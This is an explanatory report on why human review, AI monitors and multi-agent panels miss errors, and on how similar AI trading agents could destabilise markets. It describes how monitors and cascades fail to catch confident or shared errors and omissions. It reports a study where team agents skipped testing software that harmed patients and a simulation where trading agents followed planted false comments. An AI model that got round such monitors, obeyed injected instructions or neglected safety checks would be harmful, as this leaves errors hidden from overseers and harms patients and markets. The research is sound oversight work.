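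Recchia and colleagues tested another remedy in their first experiment, in which half of the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. They were more accurate than the other participants when the model was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the benefit was not significant in the planned test.

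Two other interventions did not help in these experiments. The chance to earn a bonus for good questioning made no significant difference. In the second experiment, half the participants also got a list of questions to research, written by the same model that had written the answer. They scored 73%, compared with 74% for those without the list.

A more recent trial will test whether doctors accept fewer wrong recommendations if they see the AI's general accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, is listed as still recruiting, with a start date of January 2026 and a planned enrolment of 50. If a fault makes the model confidently wrong, the confidence signal could make doctors more likely to accept the error.

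Mitchell and colleagues also suggest breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and limits on which actions need approval. Their proposal to plant known errors in reviewers' normal work is the only one that would let an organisation measure its own catch rate. If the true rate is 40%, about 92 planted errors would be enough to estimate it to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence. Planting ten a day would take about two working weeks.

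Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, but they cannot test for faults that nobody has thought of.

### Two errors out of a hundred

Even a fairly good reviewer can stop only the errors that reach them. Suppose an organisation's AI system produces 10,000 outputs a day, of which 1%, or 100, are wrong. Staff review a random 5% of the outputs and catch 40% of the errors they see:

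Outputs reviewed: 10,000 × 0.05 = 500

Errors among them: 500 × 0.01 = 5

Errors caught: 5 × 0.40 = 2

The other 98 errors get through. Reviewing every output would still let 60 through at the same catch rate, and at two minutes each it would take 42 people working eight hours a day.

As a way of discovering that the system makes mistakes, the same review looks much better. Each error has a 0.05 × 0.40 = 2% chance of being both reviewed and caught. If the errors are independent, the chance of catching at least one of the 100 that day is

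1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Review can therefore reveal a fault even if it stops very few wrong outputs, but how much it reveals depends on whether someone investigates the flags. If reviewers also flag 10% of the correct outputs, as the experts in the video study did, they will raise about 50 false alarms a day, and the two real errors will be among about 52 flags.

A particular fault may also cause only a few of the errors. If a provider's update causes ten of the 100, reviewers have an 18% chance of catching at least one of those ten on a given day. One catch is unlikely to reveal the cause. Reviewers would need 15 days on average to catch three, and would then have to notice that they were alike.

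None of this helps if reviewers cannot recognise the error. A 40% average could mean that they catch 80% of one kind of mistake and none of another. If the update causes only mistakes of the second kind, reviewers will never catch one, however long the review continues.

Which cases people review also matters. Many organisations have people review only the cases the software is uncertain about, which is a sensible way to stop more errors. Officers at the invented lender, for example, read only applications with an estimated chance of default between 4% and 15%. If the faulty update raises the weekly-paid nurse's estimate to 18%, the software refuses her and no officer opens her file. Reviewing a small random sample of automatic refusals would stop fewer errors than spending the same time on borderline cases, but it could reveal this fault.

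### Thirty reviewers and one mistake

Suppose 30 organisations of this size use the same model, and the update causes ten errors a day at each. If reviewers can recognise the error and their catches are independent, they will together catch about six on the first day. The chance that nobody catches any is about one in 430. But the six catches would probably be at six different organisations, and each reviewer could easily treat the case as a one-off.

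Reviewers' chances of catching an error may also be far from independent, because reviewers who see the same wrong output are all anchored to it. If the software describes the nurse's income as irregular, 30 officers at 30 lenders will all read her bank statements with that description in mind, and weekly deposits of slightly different amounts may seem to confirm it.

The video study shows that an AI's output can make reviewers' ratings more alike. After the experts saw the AI's scores, their agreement rose from 0.38 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their ratings also became more accurate on average, so the AI mostly moved them towards better answers. If an AI moved reviewers towards a wrong answer in the same way, their mistakes would become more alike.

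Reviewers can share a blind spot even without seeing an AI's answer, as all 12 experts did with the mistake about cell division. People in one profession often have similar training and use similar guidelines. But five of the 20 doctors flagged the missed case of diabetic ketoacidosis. If 30 hospitals had received that draft and each reviewer had an independent 25% chance of noticing the error, at least one would almost certainly have caught it.

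None of these experiments followed a shared fault through several organisations, so they cannot show how similar reviewers' mistakes would be in practice. But they suggest that an organisation should not treat approval by other companies' staff as independent evidence that a model is sound.

Within one organisation, adding up reviewers' corrections can provide evidence of a shared fault. Suppose four officers at the lender each read 20 files a day, and the update misstates the income in five of the 80 files. If the officers catch 40% of these errors, they will correct ten in a five-day week. Each officer will have seen only two or three, which may not seem unusual. A supervisor who knows that the usual total is one a week would notice the tenfold increase and could check whether it began when the update was installed. But the supervisor can count the corrections only if the officers record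 why they overruled the software, not just that they approved the loan.

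## Can AI monitors make up for the limits of human review?

Few organisations can afford to have people read everything an AI system produces. An AI monitor, a model that checks another model's outputs or actions, can read all of it. Researchers often call such a model a judge.

### How a monitor works

A deployer gives the monitor the first model's output, the material it worked from, and instructions on what to check. The hypothetical lender might send an applicant's bank statements and the software's income figures, and ask whether they match. The monitor returns a verdict or a score, often with a reason. The lender then follows its own rule to accept the figures, have the software try again, or send them to a loan officer.

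The material the monitor receives limits what it can find. If it receives only the finished figures, it might flag a monthly income of $900,000, but it cannot detect a plausible income that contradicts the statements.

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked developers of deployed AI agents how they check the agents' work. Of the 31 who answered, 74% relied on people, 52% used an AI judge and 39% used both. In separate interviews, every team with an AI judge also had human reviewers. The judge gave each answer a confidence score, and experts read the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The survey was small and mostly reached people in the researchers' own networks, so the percentages are only rough estimates.

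Monitors are also cheap. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two "decision models", which choose between permitted answers and write no text. One of them, Jev, made about 5,000 judgments for 6.3 cents. At that rate, 10,000 judgments would cost about 13 cents, compared with roughly $4 to $41 for the three ordinary language models in the same test.

A monitor can also direct staff to the outputs most likely to be wrong. In the earlier example, an organisation produces 10,000 outputs a day, 100 of them wrong, and its staff stop two errors by reading 500 outputs at random. Suppose a monitor reads everything, flags 45 of the 100 errors and wrongly flags 3% of the sound outputs. Staff then have 45 + 297 = 342 outputs to read. If they still catch 40% of the errors they see, they stop 18 errors a day instead of two while reading fewer outputs.

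But suppose ten of the 100 errors come from a provider's faulty update, and the monitor accepts all ten. If staff read only flagged outputs, they will never see those ten. Random review had an 18% chance of catching at least one of them each day.

### Why a similar model is a poor judge

A monitor is likely to accept an error that it would have made itself. One way to measure this risk is error consistency, which starts from how often two models are both right or both wrong on the same questions:

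similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a model and its monitor each answer 90% of questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. If the observed agreement is 94%, the similarity is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.67. Both are then wrong on 7% of questions. The monitor is therefore also wrong on 70% of the questions the model gets wrong, compared with 10% if their errors were independent.

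In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this into a measure called CAPA. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its first choice. A value of 0 means two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they are identical.

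Nine models without an answer key then judged the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard questions. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, though, the Llama model was right more often than the small Qwen model, 51% of the time compared with 41%.

All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation reflects accuracy, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for every judge. A judge could give a similar model a higher average score by accepting more of its wrong answers, which would let errors through, or by rejecting fewer of its right ones, which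 would not. The average score doesn't distinguish between the two.

Choosing a more accurate monitor may not solve the problem. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups. This agrees with the regression by Kim and colleagues, though tempting wrong answers could again account for part of the trend. The models are also old, and because the study is correlational, it doesn't show what would happen if a developer made a judge less similar to the model it judges.

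### A different kind of judge, wrong on the same cases

A monitor with a different design might make different mistakes. Decision models work quite differently from language models that reason before they answer, so Rao and Callison-Burch used the two kinds to test this, comparing both with human ratings of essays, chatbot replies and other texts.

Three language models had also rated the 84 cases in which the decision model Jev was most confident in a wrong rating. In 242 of their 252 verdicts (96%), they gave the same wrong rating as Jev, compared with about 50% expected if the errors had been independent. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figure was 86.5%, compared with an expected 48%.

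Some of these errors are debatable. Several people had rated 72 of Jev's 84 cases, and they disagreed on 62 of those. Where human raters are split, two AI judges that both differ from the majority may share a defensible view.

The overlap in the judges' errors still limited how much combining them could help. In a cascade, a cheap judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a more expensive one. Cascades that started with Jev often saved money. But when the second stage was one of the cheaper language models, they were at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the confidence cut-off with hindsight. The language models repeated Jev's errors most often where Jev was most confident, and a cascade does not pass those cases on. Sending people only the cases a monitor is uncertain about has the same weakness,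 because they never see the errors it makes confidently.

### Facts that are missing

AI judges also have trouble with omissions. Some doctors now use AI software to draft clinical notes from recorded consultations. To test AI judges on clinical notes, Fox and colleagues removed a fact from 293 notes and added or altered a fact in 202 others. They then gave eight versions of a judge each note and its transcript.

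When a note contained a false or altered fact, the judges scored it below the correct version 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. When a fact was missing, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, where 50% is chance. Fox and colleagues suggest that judges can compare a false statement with the transcript, but an omission leaves them nothing to examine. Changing the wording, taking eight votes and having software rewrite the instructions did not make the judges usable.

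A different procedure helped. The monitor first lists the facts in the transcript, then looks for each one in the note. Suppose 100 of 1,000 notes lack a fact. At the rates in the study, the results would be:

| Method | Omissions caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 900 sound notes |
|---|---|---|
| Best judge that scored the whole note | 8 | 59 |
| Separate check for each fact | 25 | 24 |
| One long prompt that lists and checks the facts | 37 | 56 |

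This is an improvement, but even the best method misses nearly two-thirds of the omissions. Both new methods failed when the missing fact was also mentioned elsewhere in the note, and their alarm thresholds did not work on notes from commercial products. The doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as false statements. Their task was different, but the result suggests that human review may be most valuable for catching omissions, where an AI judge is weakest.

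### Groups of AI reviewers

Some developers have several AI agents review each other's work. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) had one agent write code and four others review it for security, correctness, efficiency and readability. In each of five rounds, the reviewers rated the code's readiness for use from 1 to 5, and the first agent revised it.

Review cut the overall rate of security vulnerabilities by up to 50%. But among code with an average rating of at least 3, some vulnerabilities became more common over the rounds. One lets attackers redirect users from a trusted website to a malicious one, and another lets them forge entries in a program's logs. The writing agent kept introducing these flaws while the reviewers' ratings rose, so more of the faulty code passed.

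Ganesh and colleagues describe the reviewers' behaviour with three measures. Conformity means the ratings move closer together, polarization means their average moves towards one end of the scale, and inertia means the average changes less from one round to the next. In most of their tests, which also covered hiring and the review of scientific papers, the variance of the ratings fell by about half or more. This alone doesn't prove anything went wrong, because reviewers who correct each other's mistakes would also converge. The vulnerability counts are stronger evidence, because they show that a panel can settle on a confident rating while particular flaws spread.

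Many of the same flaws grew whichever model the agents used. The researchers also tried all six pairings of three models in which one wrote the code and another reviewed it, and some flaws still grew. If many companies relied on such panels, their separately written programs could share a weakness, and one method of attack would work on all of them.

The researchers used CodeQL, a conventional program that searches code for known weaknesses, to find the flaws. A deployer could run it too, and it would probably be more useful for finding these flaws than a fifth AI reviewer.

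### When each agent leaves the check to another

A group can also miss errors that its members are able to find. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. In the test data, 28 of 100 patients had sepsis, treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Catching 27 of the 28 would therefore cost at least

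(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

so the agents had to decide which goal to give up.

The study compared a single agent doing the whole job with a manager agent that divided it among eight coding agents using the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only one to five points for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, the gaps were 3 to 17 points, and Mythos Preview had the smallest. A deployer therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on another task.

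Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished sepsis program on real data, less likely to discover that it would harm patients, and less likely to try to fix it if they discovered the harm. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in an emergency. The explanation fits the news task less well.

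Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems in the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements and to make one coding agent responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to change any file. This brought the teams back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task, but on the news task one model's team was still eight points below that level.

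The study covers only Claude models and tasks with deliberately conflicting goals. Still, it gives deployers a reason to have a monitor test the finished system, because a monitor that checks each step separately may approve every part of a program that fails as a whole.

### A hundred planted errors

A second AI monitor can catch errors that the first one misses. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through eleven AI reviewers, some of which were the same model with different settings. The best, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. The general-purpose models together caught 91, and two commercial review tools raised the total to 93. Running the same model several times caught no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

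The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged the omission. If the eleven systems had missed errors independently at their measured rates, all eleven would have missed only about one error in 6,600. The systems therefore caught many of each other's misses, but far fewer than independent systems would have.

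Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers to catch its 71 errors, and the eleven systems together made 3,641, or about 364 per paper. The systems that caught more errors also tended to comment more. Many of these comments overlap, and some probably identify real flaws in the original papers, but somebody would have to read them. An AI model matched the comments to the planted errors and a person only spot-checked the matches, so small differences between systems mean little.

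In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges on classifying the relation between pairs of sentences. These were the same judges that were worth roughly two independent votes. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best judge alone. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases. This seems to contradict Litvak's finding, but Litvak counted an error as caught if any one system found it, whereas a majority vote discards whatever only one or two judges notice. A deployer that adds monitors to find more errors should therefore investigate anything that even one monitor flags, and plan for the extra false alarms.

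### Which errors a monitor covers

An AI monitor is most useful for catching occasional errors that leave something in the text to check, such as a mistyped drug name or an income that contradicts a bank statement. It can also check the thousands of outputs that no person will read. It is unlikely to find an omission without a list of required facts, and it may not help if it relies on the same mistaken assumption that caused the error.

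The hypothetical lender could have this last problem. A monitor that also treats weekly wages as irregular will approve the software's description of the nurse's income. If the monitor runs on the same foundation model as the software, the faulty update could change both on the same day. A monitor from another provider would avoid that shared cause, though it might still misjudge weekly wages for a different reason.

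If the monitor does detect the error, it can stop individual refusals and help reveal the fault behind them. It might flag hundreds of files in a week for the same reason, while each loan officer would have seen only two or three. But it checks only this lender's files, so the lender still would not know that its competitors had the same problem.

### Measuring the overlap

A deployer can use Ghanem's comparison of natural and planted errors to estimate how much a monitor overlaps with the model it checks. People find the natural errors by reviewing a random sample of outputs without seeing the monitor's verdicts. Including error-free outputs in the test also lets the deployer measure the monitor's false alarms.

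Suppose the monitor catches 80% of the planted errors but only 45% of the model's own. If a share s of the model's errors lies in a blind spot common to both, and the monitor catches 80% of the rest, then

0.80 × (1 − s) = 0.45

and s is about 44%. The estimate assumes that the planted errors are otherwise as hard to find as the natural ones. Staff may well plant errors that are too easy, which would make the blind spot look larger than it is.

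For k monitors, Kohli converts the average correlation φ between their errors into an effective number of independent votes, which follows from the earlier formula for the variance of an average:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

By this method, panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, although a vote among the people who supplied the labels also determined which answers counted as correct.

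Kohli found that the estimate stabilised after about 200 labelled examples, but those judges were wrong about a third of the time. If a deployer's system errs on 1% of outputs, 200 examples will contain about two errors. A reasonable estimate of the monitor's catch rate needs about 100 errors, so reviewers would have to check about 10,000 outputs, or more if they miss some errors. Errors are easier to collect from complaints and overturned decisions, but these include only errors that somebody has already noticed.

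None of these tests will reveal a blind spot that the reviewers share with both models, because the reviewers will label those errors as correct. Where possible, the deployer should include cases whose true outcome it learned later, such as an applicant whose payslips confirmed her income. It should also repeat the tests whenever either provider updates its model, since an update to one model can change how much their errors overlap.

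## How can AI systems that each work well destabilise a market?

Reviewers and AI monitors look for wrong outputs, but some systemic failures don't involve any. In the earlier factory closure example, every lender's model correctly raised its estimate of default risk, and the harm came from all the lenders cutting back at once. Financial markets are especially prone to this because trading systems both react to prices and move them.

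### How the feedback works

Suppose a trading system sells when the price of a stock falls, to limit its owner's losses. Its sales push the price down slightly further. If other firms use similar systems, those systems sell too, and they all respond to the lower price by selling more.

Let r be the further fall that these sales cause for each dollar of the previous fall. A $1 fall caused by outside news then leads to a second fall of r dollars, a third of r² and so on. If r is less than 1, the total is

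1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r) dollars

With an r of 0.5, the $1 fall becomes $2, and with an r of 0.9 it becomes $10. If r is 1 or more, the price keeps falling until something else stops it.

Suppose that each firm's system contributes 0.009 to r. A firm that tests its system in a simulated market without similar systems will find that a $1 fall becomes about $1.01, which is too small a change to cause much concern. If 100 firms run such systems, r is 0.9 and the same $1 fall becomes $10, even though every firm's test was accurate.

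The effect depends on the systems reacting in the same direction. If half of them bought after a fall as strongly as the other half sold, their orders would cancel and r would be zero. Similar systems can also steady a market. If they all estimate a stock's value well, they will buy when it is too cheap and push the price back up.

### Knight Capital: a fault in one firm

Some automated trading disasters are not systemic failures. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. In a 2013 order, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the loss to Knight's own software and controls.

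Knight had installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to stock exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, which was still on the eighth server. An earlier software change had disconnected the part that stopped this function when an order was complete, so it kept sending orders. While processing 212 small customer orders, the system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

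Several project-level controls could have prevented or limited the loss. Nobody checked the technician's work. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated the old function on those too.

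Knight's orders affected other investors by moving the prices of many stocks. But the fault was in one firm, which had all the information it needed to find it. A limit that automatically blocked orders would have stopped most of the damage.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The flash crash was different because many firms' systems contributed to it while working more or less as designed. According to a joint report published that September by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, it began on an afternoon when traders were already nervous. At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion.

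The fund's algorithm targeted sales equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. This is reasonable if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them on, often to each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

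The fund's algorithm responded to the higher volume by selling faster. If traders pass the same contracts around and make 10,000 extra trades in a minute, an algorithm that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume will sell about 900 more contracts in the next minute, even though no new investor wants to buy. The E-mini's price fell by more than 5% in less than five minutes.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and soon began to recover.

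Many individual stocks kept falling because the pause did not cover them. Firms' own safeguards added to the problem. Many firms had set their trading systems to stop temporarily after a sharp price move so that staff could check data and risks. This protected each firm, but when many withdrew together, some stocks had almost no buyers left. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices more than 60% away from their levels just before the crash, some at a penny or less.

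Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues later studied the E-mini market and found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. A drift monitor that compared one of these traders' systems with its own past behaviour might therefore have raised no alarm.

### What the trading halt did

A firm's limits can stop only its own orders. In the example with 100 similar systems, switching one off lowers r from 0.9 to 0.891, so a $1 fall still becomes about $9.17. Stopping those orders can make the fall worse if the firm was one of the remaining buyers.

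The exchange's pause stopped everyone's orders at once, so for five seconds no new trades could set off further selling, and buyers had time to return. The exchange stopped the harm within seconds without needing to know which firm had started the fall or why. Investigators took almost five months to publish their explanation.

Trading halts can also backfire, because investors who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it begins. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and the regulator suspended the rule, saying it had drawn prices towards the level that triggers a halt.

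A trading halt can interrupt a rapid exchange of orders between machines, but if every trader has the same false information, they may all start selling again when the market reopens.

### Do language models trade alike?

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on 64 invented market scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between a stock's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' opinions. For each model, the researchers removed the part of its orders that the price gap explained, then measured how closely the remaining parts matched across models.

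More capable pairs of models matched more closely, whether general ability was measured by an academic test or by a ranking based on users' preferences. Coming from the same provider made no significant difference. Averaging the models' orders could at best reduce the variance of the remaining part to about half that of a single model, as the earlier formula for shared errors predicts.

But this remaining part is not necessarily an error, because it includes the models' responses to trends and analysts' opinions, and two good traders might respond to those in similar ways. Less capable models may also answer more erratically, which would make them look less alike even if they shared underlying tendencies.

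The p-values of 0.001 or less may also overstate the certainty of the result, because the analysis does not appear to account for the overlap between pairs. Seven models form 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so one unusual model can affect more than a quarter of the data.

The finding about providers has even less evidence behind it. Ross and colleagues list eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company. That is far too few to show that the provider doesn't matter, so their claim that using more providers "does not address the dominant driver" of correlated failures goes well beyond the evidence.

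### The same agents with good and bad information

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one stock over 100 rounds. Its true value rose from $100 to $120 after a third of the rounds and fell to $90 after two-thirds. At first all the traders bought and sold at random. The researchers gradually replaced them with agents based on a language model, using one model at a time, and measured the average gap between the stock's price and its true value.

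The agents received a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value, and the pricing error shrank as their number grew. When they made up the whole market, the average error was about $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three on general tests, but it placed smaller orders in response to the same price gap, so it corrected the price more slowly.

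In another experiment, every agent received eight comments each round claiming that the estimate overstated the stock's value by 25% to 30% and telling it to trade on the lower figure. An agent that fully believed them would value a $120 stock at $92 to $96.

The pricing error now grew as more agents joined. When agents made up the whole market, the error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Every order the agents placed had moved the price towards its true value when the comments were neutral, so a firm that tested its agent only with neutral comments would have seen a perfect score. With false comments, only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did so.

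This is good evidence that a shared false source can turn a stabilising group of agents into a destabilising one, at least in a simulation. The size of the effect may not carry over to real markets:

- Each condition had only three or five runs, and there was only one stock.
- The false comments included an instruction, so the experiment partly tested whether the agents would obey it.
- The market had no well-informed traders who could profit by buying the underpriced stock.
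- Each market used a single language model, so the study could not test whether a mixture would have done better.

Developers have also released much stronger models since. These may be better at rejecting false comments, or they may all accept the same false comments if those are more convincing.

The experiment does not establish the claim in the paper's title either. Sonnet, the most capable model, sent the largest share of its orders in the wrong direction, but three models are too few to show a trend. The researchers also did not vary the similarity of the agents on its own, so the simulation can't show how much of the extra error came from similarity between models and how much from the false comments every agent received.

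### Investors that learn and investors that reason

A second set of experiments compared two kinds of AI. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, simulated investors in a fund who must decide whether to withdraw their money early. If many withdraw, the fund has to sell assets at a loss, which leaves less for those who stay. An investor may therefore withdraw from a healthy fund because others might do so.

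Economic theory predicts that all investors will withdraw when the fund's investments are very weak and stay when they are very strong. In between, either outcome can sustain itself, because each investor does best by doing what the others do.

Some of the simulated investors used Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how well each choice pays. The others were language models that reasoned from a written description of the situation. When the investments could not default, both kinds behaved as predicted at the extremes. In the middle range, the Q-learning investors all switched from staying to withdrawing at the same point, while the language models split.

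When Anand and colleagues added a risk of default, the Q-learning investors all withdrew even from strong funds. The researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. For example, suppose that withdrawing always pays 1, while staying pays 1.5 four times out of five and nothing otherwise. Staying pays 1.2 on average, so it is the better choice. But if the system gives a 20% weight to its latest experience, a single default lowers its estimate for staying to

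0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.96

The system now prefers to withdraw. It learns more about staying only if it occasionally tries staying again, so one bad experience can have a lasting effect. Each investor follows its learning rule correctly, and together they cause a run that makes them all worse off.

The language models reasoned about average returns and did not learn from repeated losses, so they did not react in this way. Their weakness was that they were unpredictable. The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, explains that in the middle range, identical models with identical instructions formed different beliefs about what the others would do. When each model received its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund, their beliefs became more alike, and they acted much as theory predicts.

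This finding suggests that similar models are not always dangerous. Anand and colleagues' language models became more predictable when they agreed, while those in Ross and colleagues' market did damage when they agreed on something false. The finding also shows that copies of the same model can act differently. A firm might test one agent once and see it stay in the fund for sensible reasons, and another copy might then withdraw for equally sensible reasons.

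Both studies are simulations, and the fund game is deliberately simple. The Q-learning results may be more relevant to current markets, because trading firms already use reinforcement learning, the family of trial-and-error methods that includes Q-learning. The ECB summary cites an estimate that machine-learning trading algorithms account for 60% to 70% of share trading in the US and other major markets.

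### What fund holdings can show

Real investment records would be more persuasive than simulations if they showed who used AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, Meng and Chen (2026) used 99.5 million holdings that 10,957 investment managers reported to the SEC between 2013 and 2024. They conclude that AI makes extreme losses 18% to 54% larger, so a 10% loss would become 11.8% to 15.4%.

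This range comes from a model and not from comparing the losses of investors with and without AI. The model uses the same multiplier as the feedback example, 1/(1 − r), with r between 0.15 and 0.35. In their version,

r = φρβ/λ′

Here φ is the share of investors using AI, ρ is how similar their AI systems' signals are, and β is how strongly prices affect the values the systems are trying to predict. λ′ measures how much orders move the price. Meng and Chen estimate φ at about 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28.

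The estimate of φ is the main problem. The filings show what each manager owned but not how the manager chose it, so Meng and Chen infer AI use from the fact that managers' holdings became more alike. Holdings can converge for other reasons, such as the growth of index funds and of a few very large technology companies. Because the estimate already treats similar holdings as evidence of AI use, they can't also be independent evidence that AI makes holdings similar.

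Meng and Chen try to separate cause from coincidence by predicting each manager's use of AI from how receptive the manager was to technology in an earlier period and how much other managers' holdings converged, so their method still relies on convergence. They also found that mentions of AI in company filings had increased more than fiftyfold, but a company can mention AI without using it to choose investments.

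Another, more informative test by Meng and Chen compares the spread of managers' returns in calm and stressful periods. If AI investors rely on similar signals, the spread of their returns should be about the same in both. Under stress, the spread was 1.08 times as large in the group classified as AI users and 1.41 times as large in the human-driven group. This fits their theory, provided they classified the managers correctly. As Meng and Chen acknowledge, the data are also quarterly and include few crises, so they provide little evidence about events that last minutes.

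Part of the model also seems to contradict Meng and Chen's description of it. They write that AI reduces market depth, which is a market's ability to absorb orders without large price changes. But they define λ as the inverse of depth, and in their equation λ falls as more investors use AI, which would make the market deeper. The figure of 18% to 54% is therefore best treated as an illustration of what feedback could do rather than a measurement of AI's actual effect.

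### Which weaknesses could AI make worse?

AI would enter a financial system that already has several well-known weaknesses. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) lists five of them. It is a report from the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. The evidence that AI worsens these weaknesses is much stronger for some than for others.

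| Existing weakness | How AI might worsen it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Many institutions face the same risk | Similar models lead them to take similar positions | Simulated markets, and tests in which models make the same mistakes |
| Banks and funds promise quick withdrawals but own assets that are slow to sell | Automated investors withdraw together, or users suddenly lose trust in a model | Simulated withdrawals |
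| Institutions are closely connected | Many of them depend on the same AI supplier | Signs of dependence, but no measurement of resulting losses |
| Some services have few substitutes | A supplier fails or withdraws its model | Real outages and a real loss of access |
| Investors use borrowed money | Faster, more similar reactions force them to sell at the same time | Mainly reasoning from earlier crises |

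In June 2026, a US export-control directive led a provider to suspend two advanced models, cutting off users in Europe. Christine Lagarde, who heads both the ECB and the ESRB, described the case in a speech reported in The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). Access to one model returned weeks later, but the other remained limited to organisations that the US government had vetted. The case shows that a supplier's model can suddenly become unavailable, though the article reports no resulting financial losses.

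Cecchetti and colleagues call their list of AI's risky features "speculative and ultimately incomplete", and they do not estimate how serious each risk is. They note that flash crashes have so far done limited damage, because prices recovered quickly and few institutions were affected, but they worry that AI could spread such rapid reactions beyond high-frequency trading. In a shorter version of the report, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues suggest that trading halts may need to cover more markets and happen more often.

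The ECB's warnings have remained similarly cautious. Leitner, Singh and colleagues (2024) wrote in *The rise of artificial intelligence* that widespread use of AI might increase herding, in which investors all make the same trades. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), Weistroffer found in *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* (November 2026) that institutions could be exposed to shared risks even when they used AI for different tasks. For example, an outage of one model could harm both a bank that uses it to detect fraud and a fund that uses it to choose shares.

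Weistroffer also calls for better data on AI use, since existing surveys use different definitions and question different groups. In the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), which includes the paper, the bank's vice-president listed heavy reliance on a few outside providers as an operational risk. That reliance already exists, while a crash caused by similar language models is still conjecture.

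Few investors have given AI the freedom that the simulated agents had. Lagarde said that nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks use generative AI, but only 5% of asset managers in a 2026 survey let AI make investment recommendations or trades even partly autonomously. For now, similar models may have more influence through the people who read their analysis. If hundreds of fund managers receive the same mistaken summary of a company's results, they could all sell its shares without any AI system placing an order.

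### What validation teams and traders can see

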